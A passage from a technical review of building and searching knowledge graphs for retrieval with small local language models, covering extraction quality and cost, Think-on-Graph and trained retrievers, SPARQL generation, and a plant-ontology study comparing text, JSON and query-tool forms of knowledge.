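The condition about the coating line doesn't fit into either triple. *Wikontic* (2025), a system that builds graphs in the style of the public database Wikidata, lets the model attach qualifiers, which are extra relation-object pairs that narrow a triple. Without a qualifier, the graph would list 5% as the limit at all times.

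Next, a program merges duplicates. If another page calls the same machine "the dry-room supply fan", the graph has two fans until the two entries are merged, and a search that starts from one name can't reach a filter schedule attached to the other. *Less is More* (2025) proves that without any merging, searching the graph returns only separate triples that an ordinary search would also have selected, so any advantage of the graph has to come from the connections that merging creates.

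GraphRAG then groups closely connected entities into communities, such as everything linked to Dry Room A, and the model writes a summary of each one. These summaries help with questions about the collection as a whole. Finally, a program links each entity to the chunks that mention it and computes embeddings of the descriptions and chunks, so that a search can start from the entities most similar to the question.

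### Errors in extracted graphs

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were faulty. Most of the faulty triples (1.48% of all those checked) were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the meaning or direction of a relation, as a triple would if it had Dry Room A supplying Fan 2 when the fan supplies the room. At those rates, a graph of 100,000 triples would contain about 650 with no basis in the evidence. The check covered only triples the model had produced, so it did not measure how many relations the model missed.

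Duplicates and clutter are harder to count. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports that automatic construction often duplicates key entities or scatters them across disconnected parts of the graph. Removing the 40% of triples with the least common patterns raised accuracy from 64.85% to 65.28%. The gain is too small to mean much, but it suggests that those triples were contributing nothing. *LinearRAG* (2025) traces many such problems to extracting relations one passage at a time, without checking for those that repeat or contradict each other across the collection.

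An ontology can catch some errors, but the model has to apply it correctly. In a test reported in *GraphMERT* (2025), Qwen3 32B extracted triples about diabetes and chose relations by the similarity of their names instead of their defined meanings. When the same model later judged the triples, it flagged many of its own errors. *Wikontic* offers the model only the relations that Wikidata's rules allow between the two types of entity. Such a rule would still accept a triple that links a room to the wrong fan, because it checks only the entity types.

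### Who processes the documents

If a commercial model builds the graph, the sensitive documents leave the site no matter which model later answers the questions. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for extraction and an OpenAI model for embeddings. One version of their index uses no language model for extraction, but it still sent the full text to OpenAI for embedding. A fully local system therefore needs its own embedding model, which can be very small.

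Local extraction can also be much cheaper. Huang and colleagues paid $21 to process a 3.2-megabyte sample with GPT-4o-mini, and estimate that a 5-gigabyte legal case would cost $33,000. *RAGU* (2026) reports that a compact local model uses about 8,000 tokens per document, on a graphics card that processes about 2,000 tokens a second. At that speed, one card would take about four and a half days to process 100,000 documents, and renting it would cost a little over $100. The paper's rough estimate for GraphRAG with GPT-4o is $10,000.

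There is less evidence on how good the resulting graphs are. *GraphRAG on Consumer Hardware* (2026) ran the full pipeline on documentation for healthcare record systems, using four open-weight models on one consumer graphics card. It found the approach feasible with models of 7B and above, but did not include a cloud model for comparison. Building more elaborate graphs can fail altogether. In *ContextRAG*, Prosvirnin, Kuznetsov and Jin (2026) tried to build a HiRAG index with a local 26B model. The build made 870 model calls and used 3.5 million tokens over ten hours for 20 test tasks, then failed while constructing the graph.

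Zarrinkia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on building an index with a small model. They rebuilt the KET-RAG index with Llama-3.1-8B and a free embedding model, for about $1 per benchmark. The retrieved context contained the answer to 90.8% of questions from HotpotQA, 77.2% from MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four hops, and 81.0% from 2WikiMultiHopQA. They ran Llama on Groq, a hosted service, rather than locally, but anyone can download the model and run it on site.

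These coverage figures are weak evidence of the quality of the 8B model's triples, because KET-RAG has a second source of context. It extracts a graph from only the 80% of chunks most central to the collection. It also builds a keyword graph from all the text without a language model, linking each word to the chunks that contain it. Huang and colleagues tested these parts separately, using GPT-4o-mini and 150-token chunks.

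| Index | Cost, MuSiQue | Coverage, MuSiQue | Exact match, MuSiQue | Coverage, HotpotQA | Exact match, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain passages | $0.05 | 76.8% | 12.8% | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| Keyword graph only | $0.09 | 78.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 33.8% |
| Extracted graph only, all chunks | $24.94 | 69.6% | 17.4% | 74.6% | 31.0% |
| Full KET-RAG | $20.04 | 79.6% | 19.2% | 82.6% | 35.2% |

Extraction adds only about one point of coverage to the keyword graph, so an index with poor triples could still score close to 80%. The benefit shows up in the answers, where exact match rises by 4.6 points on MuSiQue and 1.4 on HotpotQA. Zarrinkia and colleagues compare only coverage, so we don't know whether an index built by an 8B model produces answers as good as those from an index built by a larger model. Their coverage of 90.8% on HotpotQA is eight points higher than the original index's.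 A weaker extractor probably doesn't explain the gap, and the two teams may have sampled different questions or prepared the text differently.

Chunk size is also a useful setting on a slow local machine. Using 1,200-token chunks lowered the cost of the original index on MuSiQue to $1.89, because the model had to process its instructions far less often. Coverage was still 77.0% when the program cut the chunks into short pieces for searching, but 56.8% when it did not. However, the answers were less accurate, with exact match falling from 19.2% to 14.0%.

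### Small models trained to name relations

Instead of a general 8B model, a site could run a smaller one fine-tuned for the task. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned five models with 360M to 3B parameters to name the relation between two marked entities in a sentence, choosing from a fixed list. They measured F1, which combines the share of named relations that were correct with the share of true relations that the model found.

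Across seven benchmarks of news, web and encyclopedia text, the best model under a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged 0.83, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both commercial models were given the list of relations but no examples or training for the task, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off. A 3B model tested without examples in its prompt still reached 0.82, as did RoBERTa, an older type of classifier with 125M parameters, so the advantage likely comes from training. Size mattered little on these benchmarks, where the 3B version of Qwen2.5 scored no higher than the 0.5B version.

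Each training run used up to 200,000 labelled examples and took between 16 and 22 hours on one consumer graphics card. A small firm could run this training, but few firms have 200,000 sentences labelled with their own relations. A firm with an equipment database could generate labels by finding sentences that mention two items the database already links. This older technique, called distant supervision, produces noisy labels and covers only relations already in the database.

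The test also leaves out part of a real extractor's work, which includes finding the entities and deciding which of many possible pairs are related, when most are not. *LightKGG* (2025) starts from the observation that small models are good at identifying entities but weaker on complex relations, which suggests that a small model could find the entities and a trained relation model could identify the relations. Christou and Tsoumakas did not test this combination. Their smallest models also tended to miss implied relations, such as the one between a person and the school they graduated from. Others invented labels by combining names from different lists. A program can reject an invented label automatically, but it can't detect a missing relation that way.

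### Indexes that need no model for extraction

Older grammar-based software can also produce triples. *KGCQual* (2026) compares ClausIE, a program that splits sentences into clauses, with three commercial language models. On one dataset, ClausIE had an error score of 0.223, compared with 0.277 for the best commercial model. On another, it beat two of the three models. Its relations are phrases from the text, so "supplies", "feeds" and "delivers air to" stay separate until someone maps them to one relation.

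Other indexes drop named relations. *LinearRAG* connects each entity to the sentences and passages that mention it. *ContextRAG* embeds every chunk and groups the chunks into clusters, letting a chunk belong partly to several clusters. It then adds nodes for pairs of clusters to link related topics. Some of these nodes cover the chunks in either cluster, and others cover the chunks that belong strongly to both.

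For 130 test tasks, *ContextRAG* used 30 model calls and 22,073 tokens, all to write cluster summaries. Prosvirnin and colleagues estimate that HiRAG would have needed 23 million tokens, extrapolating from their failed run. ContextRAG's answers scored 33.6% F1, but no HiRAG run was completed on the same models, so the effect of skipping extraction on accuracy is unknown. The method also does more work when a question is asked, averaging 3.9 model calls per question against two for HiRAG. This suits a collection that changes often and gets few questions. The limits of such methods depend on what replaces extraction. Yue et al. (2026), in *LiteSemRAG*, criticise an earlier model-free system for relying on surface wording and simple statistics, which can hurt it on multi-hop questions.

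### A graph for each question

In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a small knowledge graph only when a question arrives. One example asks which play ultimately inspired Bernstein's *Symphonic Dances*, which Dag Achatz transcribed for piano. The model extracts the names in the question, then uses its own parameters to add that the dances come from *West Side Story*. It searches for more evidence, adds that *Romeo and Juliet* inspired *West Side Story*, and follows these links to the answer.

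With Meta's Llama 4 Scout, this method scored 37.1% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 16.6% for ordinary text retrieval. On HotpotQA it scored 54.8%, compared with 48.3%. The smallest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and adding the search step raised its HotpotQA score only from 46.5% to 47.8%.

The searches used Google and Wikipedia, so a local version would need to search the organisation's own files instead. The expansion step is a bigger obstacle for small models because it relies on knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and small models have less of it. For a question about Fan 2, no model can add anything until the search finds the right manual.

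### Keeping the store up to date

A store can also persist and grow with use. In *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026), a local 2B model answers the questions and a large "teacher" model writes the store. When a search finds nothing close enough to the question, the teacher writes an encyclopedia-style section on the topic. On 250 questions, mostly about obscure facts, the 2B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 84%.

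The teacher in these tests was GLM 4.7, running on the hosted service Cerebras, so the system was not fully local. The teacher wrote the sections from its own parameters, not from the user's documents. When Hovagimian asked the same 250 questions again, the system still made 0.54 teacher calls per question, each of which sent the topic to Cerebras. A looser matching rule later reduced that to 0.24 without hurting accuracy. The software can use a local teacher, but a model with enough knowledge in its parameters would need a much larger machine.

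The upkeep routine is easier to reuse. The teacher gives each section an expiry time, from minutes for prices to a year for stable facts, and renews an expired section only when a question requires it. An offline pass then merges overlapping sections. In the test, this pass took 160 teacher calls and reduced 442 sections to 300, while accuracy stayed steady.

An extracted graph needs similar care. Prosvirnin and colleagues point out that extraction has to be repeated whenever the collection changes or the operator changes the chunking or the model. Community summaries need rewriting when their entities change. If an old manual gives a limit of 5% and a new one gives 4%, the graph may contain both. Removing a withdrawn document means finding every triple that came from it, which is possible only if the system has kept the links to source chunks.

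A hand-built ontology takes expert labour, and Wu and colleagues note that curated graphs are hard to maintain where facts change quickly. Small corrections are easy, though, since an engineer edits only one entry when a plant replaces Fan 2. Curating by hand works for a single air-handling plant, as in *Narrow and Deep*, but not for half a million e-mails and tickets.

The two approaches can be combined. Experts define the types and relations, which change slowly, and a model fills in the facts from the documents. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe an existing system, KAG, that works this way and extracts facts more reliably but needs even more model calls. On an organisation's own hardware, the extra calls add no usage fees, but they lengthen a rebuild that already takes days.

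## Searching a knowledge graph with a small model

A graph can hold millions of triples, but answering a question usually takes only two or three of them. The obvious way to find them is to start at an entity named in the question and follow relations outward. An entity may have hundreds of relations, so the search has to choose among them at every step. Many systems use the language model to make that choice, which small models do badly.

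Most of the tests use Freebase, a public graph of general facts that Google closed in 2016, and two sets of questions written for it. WebQSP questions need one or two hops, and questions in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) need up to four. The usual score is Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's top answer is correct.

### Think-on-Graph

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method of this kind. It needs no training and works with any language model. An example question is "What type of government is used in the country with Northern District?"

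1. The model picks out the entities in the question, in this case Northern District, and a program finds them in the graph.
2. The program lists every relation that leads into or out of Northern District.
3. The model scores the relations for usefulness and keeps the best three. Good choices are "country" and "administrative parent".
4. The program fetches the entities at the other end of those relations, and the model again keeps at most three. Both relations lead to Israel.
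5. The model judges whether the triples collected so far answer the question. They say nothing about government, so the program returns to step 2 and lists the relations of Israel. The model should now choose "form of government", which leads to "Parliamentary system".
6. Once the model judges that it has enough, it answers from the triples. If three rounds don't produce enough, it answers from its own parameters.

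If the method keeps N paths at each step and runs for D rounds, it calls the model at most 2ND + D + 1 times. Sun and colleagues set both N and D to 3, which gives up to 18 calls for scoring, 3 for judging and 1 for answering. Making 22 calls for one question is slow on a single local machine.

Think-on-Graph reported that a small model using a knowledge graph could beat GPT-4 without one. The small model was Llama-2-70B, which ran on eight data-centre graphics cards. In the better of two variants, it scored 57.6% on CWQ and 68.9% on WebQSP, against 46.0% and 67.3% for GPT-4 alone. With the graph, GPT-4 reached 69.5% and 82.6%.

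### The same method with models of 8B and below

*The Role of Exploration Modules in Small Language Models* (Cheng, Chew and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment with five models that are small by today's standards. Each model answered the questions with chain-of-thought prompting and no graph, and then with Think-on-Graph. In two further conditions, the small model only read the triples, after something else had chosen the relations and entities. The table gives exact match in percent, with WebQSP first and CWQ second.

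| Model | No graph | Model searches | Text matcher searches | GPT-4.1 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 27.2 / 12.9 | 21.0 / 8.1 | 26.2 / 12.3 | 57.8 / 30.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | 37.3 / 12.7 | 38.2 / 14.0 | 51.1 / 15.2 | 67.2 / 30.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 52.2 / 27.3 | 52.0 / 27.0 | 60.5 / 29.1 | 73.6 / 42.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.4 / 27.5 | 63.7 / 30.0 | 67.1 / 33.1 | 74.6 / 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3 / 29.1 | 56.9 / 29.6 | 64.2 / 32.5 | 77.2 / 45.1 |
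| GPT-4.1 | 71.0 / 45.7 | 81.3 / 54.0 | – | – |

Searching the graph raised GPT-4.1's score by 10 points on WebQSP and 8 on CWQ. The small models gained almost nothing on average. Their reported means went from 45.6% to 46.4% on WebQSP and from 21.9% to 21.7% on CWQ. The small WebQSP gain seems to come mostly from an arithmetic error, because the five scores without the graph average 46.3%, not 45.6%.

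On the Northern District question, one of the failures, the small model's search produced two triples, both linking Northern District to Israel, but never fetched Israel's form of government. The model accurately replied that the triples did not include the type of government. When given the triples that GPT-4.1 had found, which included (Israel, form of government, Parliamentary system), it answered correctly.

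Cheng and colleagues tested whether the small models' only problem was formatting their output. Forcing every model to write its choices in a fixed structure removed most of the formatting errors, but the small models' choices came no closer to GPT-4.1's.

The last column shows how much of the deficit comes from the search. When Llama-3-8B did its own search, it scored 24 points below GPT-4.1 on both question sets. With GPT-4.1's triples, it was 4 points behind on WebQSP and 9 behind on CWQ. So a small model is far better at reading a good subgraph than at finding one. The last column may slightly overstate how well the small models read, since GPT-4.1 also chose which entities to keep and could have used what it already knew to favour the right answer. This setup is also not local, because it sends the questions and parts of the graph to OpenAI.

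A local alternative is to have a text matcher choose among the relations and entities. The best one tested, GTR, is a dense retriever with about 110 million parameters, which here compares the question with relation and entity names instead of passages. It was not trained for this task, and using it cuts the language model's calls from 22 to 4. With GTR, Qwen2-7B had the best scores of any fully local combination, 67.1% and 33.1%. Both are below GPT-4.1's scores without a graph.

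The paper reports that GTR and a similar matcher improved on both baselines for every small model, but the 0.5B model was an exception and did best with no graph. BM25, the word-matching method that did so well on company documents, was a poor substitute, cutting Llama-3-8B's WebQSP score to 45.6%, perhaps because a relation name has only two or three words to match.

Sun and colleagues had found that replacing ChatGPT's choices with those of SentenceBERT, a matcher of about GTR's size, lowered the WebQSP score from 76.2% to 66.3%. The two results are compatible, since a matcher can be worse than ChatGPT at choosing relations and still better than a 7B model.

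Cheng and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences in the table are unreliable. For example, they report 54.0% for GPT-4.1 with Think-on-Graph on CWQ in the main results and 57.5% in an appendix. Llama-3-8B's gain of about 4 points from GTR could be noise, but the gain of 15 to 20 points from GPT-4.1's search could not. The small models all date from 2024, and newer ones do better.

### Splitting the search between two models

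In *Delegate or Pay*, published in November, Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) tested current models with a different division of the work. One of their examples asks for the head coach of the football club Inter Milan. The club has 199 relations in Freebase, and the right one leads to 73 records of past and present managers. In Think-on-Graph, the model that plans the search must also read lists like these.

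Terrenzi and Ayvaz give the lists to a separate decision model, which only returns a probability for each option. The language model, which they call the navigator, sends a description of the information it needs and gets back a short summary, such as the relation chosen and the number of results. For Inter Milan, the decision model chose the manager relation, reduced the 73 records to 3 and picked the most recent. Neither model was trained on the question sets.

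The researchers varied the size of each model on WebQSP. With a 320B navigator, a 4B decision model scored 88.7%, close to the 89.7% of a 27B model, while a 2B model scored 84.3% and a 0.6B model 77.8%. They then kept the 4B decision model and changed the navigator.

| Navigator | Hits@1, WebQSP | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 70.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.6% | 2.8% |
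| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.1% | 1.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 320B | 88.7% | 1.3% |

A model of about 4B is therefore enough to choose relations if it is built for that task, but planning the search takes a larger one. A site could run the 27B and 4B models on one server with graphics cards. With the 9B navigator, both models are small, and the system scores only 4 points below the one with the 320B navigator. The 9B model needs its reasoning mode to do this, and the score falls to 79.0% without it.

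The search method also matters a great deal. Terrenzi and Ayvaz reran the original Think-on-Graph with the 320B model and got 71.8%, well below the 9B navigator with the newer tools. Search-on-Graph, in which the model reads the lists in full, scored 90.4% with the same 320B model but required it to read almost five times as much text as their navigator.

These results do not show how much the graph helps the small navigators, because there is no score without it. Terrenzi and Ayvaz also varied the navigator only on WebQSP, the easier set. On CWQ, even the full-size system's score fell from 85% on questions where no list had more than five rows to 42% on questions where at least one list had more than 500.

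### Training a small model to find the facts

The other remedy is to train small components around the language model. *LightPROF* (Ao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 7B or 8B model, which it leaves unchanged. A small text encoder predicts how many hops a question needs. A program collects the chains of relations of that length that start from the question's entity, and a language model ranks them. The program then fetches the facts along the best chains, and a trained adapter compresses each path into a single vector, which goes into the prompt in place of text.

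LightPROF with Llama-3-8B scored 83.8% on WebQSP and 59.3% on CWQ. Ao and colleagues compare this with Think-on-Graph running on Llama-2-70B, which scored 68.9% and 57.6%, and with StructGPT, a related method, running on ChatGPT, which scored 72.6% and 54.3%. Of the three, only LightPROF was trained on these question sets. Llama-3-8B also belongs to a newer generation than Llama-2-70B, and in their table it scores higher on WebQSP even without a graph, 66.8% to 57.4%. LightPROF with Llama-2-7B is a fairer match for the 70B system. It scored higher on WebQSP, 71.2% to 68.9%, but clearly lower on CWQ, 48.5% to 57.6%.

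LightPROF's scores also can't be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Llama-3-8B without a graph scored 48.9% on CWQ in one paper and 29.1% in the other. Scoring rules alone can change a result by several points. RoG, an earlier 7B system, scored 80.0% on WebQSP when only its first listed answer counted and 85.7% when any listed answer did.

In Ao and colleagues' own tests, the 8B system still scored 80.4% on WebQSP with an untrained adapter, but 53.4% with randomly chosen paths, which is worse than with no graph. Finding the right paths therefore matters much more than how the model receives them.

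RoG's scores come from *Less is More*, a 2024 paper on trained retrievers (not the paper of the same name on merging duplicate entities). The 2024 paper's retriever has only 220 million parameters. It writes a chain of relations, such as "office holder" followed by "office position or title", and a program follows the chain from a known starting entity. Relation names in Freebase are long, so the retriever treats each relation as a single new word in its vocabulary and only has to produce two or three of these words.

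This retriever's triples contained 85.5% of the correct answers on WebQSP and 72.3% on CWQ. RoG, which uses a 7B model for the same job, reached 79.9% and 67.9%. A Llama-3-8B reader, also trained on the task, scored 86.5% and 66.4% with the retrieved triples, while the same reader trained without triples scored 65.3% and 38.1%. A 3B retriever raised the scores by only about a point. *RJE* (2025), which also retrieves facts with a small text encoder, reports a narrower gap between larger models and the 3B and 8B Llama models.

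Researchers can also train the language model to search for itself. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a tool that returns the triples around any entity. Before training, the model scored 50.9% on WebQSP and 35.3% on CWQ with the tool, worse than the 62.2% and 42.0% it could reach without the tool. Cheng and colleagues found the same failure.

To produce training examples, a 235B teacher model received each question with the database query that answers it, and used the tool to follow the correct path through the graph. The 8B model learned to imitate these examples, then trained by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer and a small deduction for unnecessary searches. It scored 91.7% on WebQSP and 88.7% on CWQ, and a 4B model with the same training scored 91.5% and 89.4%. The 320B model in Terrenzi and Ayvaz's system, which had no such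 training, scored 89.7% and 81.6%.

On these benchmarks, a trained 4B model does at least as well as an untrained model 80 times its size. However, the test questions closely resemble the training questions, and Sun, Hao and colleagues trained a separate model for each question set.

A scaled-down version of this training produced smaller gains. In *KG-Hopper*, Wang and Yu (2026) trained a 7B model on 500 worked examples and 2,000 practice questions. Its score on CWQ rose from 44.8% to 61.1%, compared with 54.4% for GPT-4o-mini using the same graph tool. The trained model beat GPT-4o-mini on five of eight benchmarks.

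Even before training, the 7B model scored 26 points higher on WebQSP with Wang and Yu's tool than without it, while the 8B model in the previous study scored 11 points lower with that study's tool. A likely reason is that Wang and Yu's tool selects the relevant relations itself and returns only the matching facts.

### Writing a database query

A model can also leave the whole search to the database. Graph databases accept queries in a language called SPARQL. For the invented factory, a query for the humidity limit that applies to Fan 2 would look like this:

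```
SELECT ?limit
WHERE {
  :Fan_2 :supplies ?room .
  ?room :has_humidity_limit ?limit .
}
```

The words with question marks are unknowns. The database finds every combination of room and limit that makes both lines true and returns the limit, 5%. The model never receives the relations of Fan 2 or has to choose among them step by step. A query can also count, sort and compare, for example to list all rooms with a limit below 10%. *Less is More* describes conditions such as "less than" as a weakness of methods that follow chains of relations.

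A model that writes a query has to get everything right in one attempt. If it writes "feeds" where the graph has "supplies", the query returns nothing. Even a correct query fails when the graph lacks the fact. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about Australia's majority party, on a graph with no majority-party relation. A query returned nothing, while Think-on-Graph found the prime minister in the graph and supplied the party from facts the model had learned in training. A small model has fewer such facts to draw on.

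Small models can learn to write such queries well. ChatKBQA, a 13B model trained on pairs of questions and queries, scored 86.0% on CWQ, compared with 67.5% for the best system in *Less is More*. *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B to write SPARQL and found no consistent improvement with size. Other components had supplied each model with a list of likely entities and relations, so it only had to assemble the query. Model size seems to matter much less once something else has narrowed the choices, as with Think-on-Graph.

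The approach also works outside benchmarks. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in regular use that answers questions from several separately hosted bioinformatics databases. The system came first of eight entries in the challenge. According to *SPARQL-LLM* (2025), its F1 scores were between 0.72 and 0.78 on DBpedia, a public graph, and between 0.81 and 0.85 on a corporate one. The challenge ranked whole systems, so its results don't show how small the model inside could be.

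### What a site would have to supply

Most of these tests give the system the correct starting entity. A real user might type "the dry-room supply fan", and the system would first have to work out that this means Fan 2. Terrenzi and Ayvaz list ChatKBQA at 82.7% on CWQ when it identifies the entities itself, about three points below its best reported score. The drop could be larger in a factory whose staff have several names for each machine.

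The graph must also be clean. Freebase is much tidier than a graph that a small model extracts from manuals, where unmerged duplicates can cut a search off from the facts it needs. Sun and colleagues found that even switching ChatGPT from Freebase to Wikidata, another large public graph, lowered its score on WebQSP, which was written for Freebase, from 76.2% to 68.6%. Mistakes are easy to trace, though. In one of their examples, Think-on-Graph misnamed a baseball team's spring stadium, and the path behind the answer showed that the error came from a single outdated triple, which a person could correct.

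Training questions are harder to get. Sun, Hao and colleagues used between 2,700 and 8,700 for each benchmark, each with a correct SPARQL query, and few companies have a comparable set. *Less is More* needs only questions with their answers, and it supplements a small set by having GPT-4 write ten question templates for each relation, which a program fills in with names from the graph. A company could do the same while showing the outside model only its relation names, or it could use a local model to write the templates. Templates alone are a weak substitute for real questions, though. A retriever trained only on templates found 42.5% of the answers on WebQSP and 21.2% on CWQ.

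Most of the trained systems are also tied to the graph's schema, the set of relations it uses. The retriever in *Less is More* has one vocabulary entry per relation, so it cannot produce a relation added after training. Ao and colleagues leave an encoder that works on new graphs without retraining to future work. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a trained 3B search model kept its accuracy on graphs it had not seen, which would remove much of this limitation if it held for private graphs. A company whose schema is still changing would be safer with an untrained method, such as a text matcher or the pairing of a navigator with a decision model, because these read the current relation names for each question.

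## Text in the prompt or a tool to query: how the form of knowledge matters

Small models did badly when they had to search a graph themselves, as in Think-on-Graph, and much better when something else had already found the facts. If the knowledge is small enough, a program can put all of it in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search. Younghwan Joo and Sung-il Kim of the Korea Institute of Energy Research tested this on a working plant in *Narrow and Deep*, published in October 2026. They supplied plant knowledge in several forms to models from 9B to about 750B, and the form affected the 9B model far more than the largest one.

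### One plant, 162 nodes

The plant supplies a test chamber with very dry air, like that used in industrial dry rooms. A rotor of moisture-absorbing material dries the air to a frost point near −40 °C, and a stream of air heated to about 130 °C removes the moisture from the rotor. The equipment is commercial, and several research groups use it daily.

The ontology has 162 nodes, far fewer than Freebase, but it contains a lot of information about each one. Of these, 42 are tags, the measured values and adjustable settings that the plant's controller exposes. Others describe the equipment and the unverified assumptions behind calculations, and 24 are notes on how the plant behaves in operation. According to one note, a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally.

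A program turns most of this into about 45,000 characters of ordered text, or very roughly 11,000 tokens. The text describes each sensor's known faults, the links between units and the operating limits. It leaves out 16 quantities that the plant's software calculates from the measurements, such as the energy used to remove a given amount of moisture. None of the tasks needed those quantities, so the study does not show whether any model can use them.

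### What the text added for each model

Joo and Kim built nine tasks from the plant's records. Five required the model to interpret values on the plant's display, such as a humidity reading whose label suggests the wrong location. The other four required it to diagnose a real incident. Every task had a tempting wrong answer. In one, the rotor had stopped twice outside its schedule, which looks like a fault, but the unit's automatic control had stopped it.

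OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers without information on which model had written them or what knowledge that model had received. The task score is the share of expected findings that an answer contained, plus a possible small bonus on some tasks. The avoidance rate is the share of trials in which the model avoided the main misjudgment.

The four models avoided the main misjudgment in 60.5% of trials when given only the tag names, units and quality flags that an operator sees on the display. Adding the text raised this to 80.2% and increased the average task score from 0.566 to 0.777. Before the test, Joo and Kim had registered a prediction that larger models would gain more, but the task scores did not support this. In the table, each model's score without the text is its score with the text minus its published gain.

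| Model | Tag names only | With the text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.502 | 0.737 | +0.235 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.587 | 0.765 | +0.178 |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B | 0.499 | 0.712 | +0.213 |
| GLM-5.2, about 750B | 0.672 | 0.891 | +0.219 |

With the text, the 9B model scored 0.737, higher than the 0.672 that GLM-5.2, the largest model, scored without it. But anyone who can run GLM-5.2 can give it the text too, and it then scores 0.891. The 9B model trailed by 0.170 when neither model had the text and by 0.154 when both did, so the text improved both models but hardly narrowed the gap.

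The true gap could have moved more than that in either direction. The 95% intervals around the gains are about 0.3 wide, and GLM-5.2 reached the maximum score in about half of its trials with the text, which may have hidden part of its gain. The four models also come from four developers, so they differ in more than size.

The gain came almost entirely from tasks whose answer was in the text. On three such tasks, the avoidance rate rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. On two diagnosis tasks whose lessons were missing from the text, it changed by +13 and −3 points, and on the remaining four tasks the models already avoided the misjudgment with tag names alone. The experiment mostly shows that a 9B model can find the relevant statement in a long technical text and apply it. This is useful to know because small models used passages badly in Pandey's tests, but it gives little evidence of how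 a model handles problems whose answers nobody has written down.

O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, proposes checking this kind of result by asking how well a verbatim copy of the supplied text would score. In O'Hare's test, ten models answered questions about an ontology of 8,146 concepts. Supplying the relevant part of the ontology raised the share of expected names in their answers from 0.265 to about 0.92, but a verbatim copy of that part would have scored 0.964. It is harder to score well by copying in Joo and Kim's test, because the model has to work out which statement applies to the readings it is given.

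Nine tasks from one plant are also a small sample. The statistical evidence for the gain in avoidance is very strong if the gain is assumed to be the same for every task, but much weaker (p = 0.025) if it can vary between tasks, which it clearly did. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed well with the first judge on 121 sampled trials, but the human check covered only seven.

### The same plant knowledge in other forms

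Joo and Kim also shuffled the sentences of the text, supplied the whole ontology as JSON (a data format of nested labels and values), put the plant's documents behind a search tool, and gave the models three query functions. These functions let a model look up a node, follow its links and list its assumptions.

| What the model received | 9B | About 750B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag names only | 0.502 | 0.672 | 0.170 |
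| Ordered text | 0.737 | 0.891 | 0.154 |
| Text with sentences shuffled | 0.666 | 0.848 | 0.182 |
| Whole ontology as JSON | 0.673 | 0.900 | 0.227 |
| Documents behind a search tool | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.233 |
| Ontology behind query tools | 0.407 | 0.911 | 0.504 |

GLM-5.2 did about equally well with the text, the JSON and the query tools. The 9B model did best with the ordered text and scored lower with the query tools than with no ontology. The search tool helped it very little, although the documents contained more than the text. Across all four models, only 21 of 108 trials with the search tool included a search.

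The 9B model tried the query tools in 23 of 27 trials but returned no answer in 13 of the 27. In one logged trial on the rotor stops, it asked twice for a node that does not exist and then gave no answer. On the same task, GLM-5.2's fifth call fetched the description of the unit's automatic control, which explained the stops. If the 9B model's average score counts the 13 unanswered trials as zero, the other 14 averaged about 0.79, which would mean that the model handled the facts well when it answered. If the average excludes the unanswered trials, the model did poorly even when it answered.

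Size does not fully explain which models can use the tools. Gemma 4 31B called them in 24 trials and scored 0.737, close to its score with the text. EXAONE 4.5 33B called them in 2 trials and scored 0.486, about the same as with tag names alone. Joo and Kim added the JSON and query-tool versions after registering the study, and each model had only 27 trials per form, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise, but the gap of 0.504 is too large for that.

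One advantage of query tools is that each call leaves a record of the node behind a statement, so an operator can check the statement. Joo and Kim still advise against replacing the text with tools unless the model has been shown to use them.

Order may matter less for triples than for prose. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six cloud models sets of 50 triples in five orders and found no measurable difference. This is probably because a triple makes sense by itself, while a sentence about "this sensor" depends on the sentence before it.

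In Canedo's tests, notation mattered only for one-hop questions. The formats that did worse on these gave relations as code numbers instead of readable names, and the spread between formats was 2.6 times larger for weaker models than for stronger ones. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern, with average scores of 0.42 for simple JSON and about 0.35 for two formats that use long web identifiers. A site that sends triples to a small model should therefore write "has humidity limit" instead of an internal code.

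The scores of Canedo's models depended on whether the prompt contained the triples needed for the answer. When it did, replacing all the other triples with unrelated ones changed the score by 0.003. Replacing every triple, including the needed ones, lowered the score from 0.579 to 0.005 when the models were told to use only the supplied facts. Small models probably tolerate less irrelevant text than these cloud models do. Still, the result supports putting a small ontology into the prompt whole, because then no search step can miss the part that a question needs.

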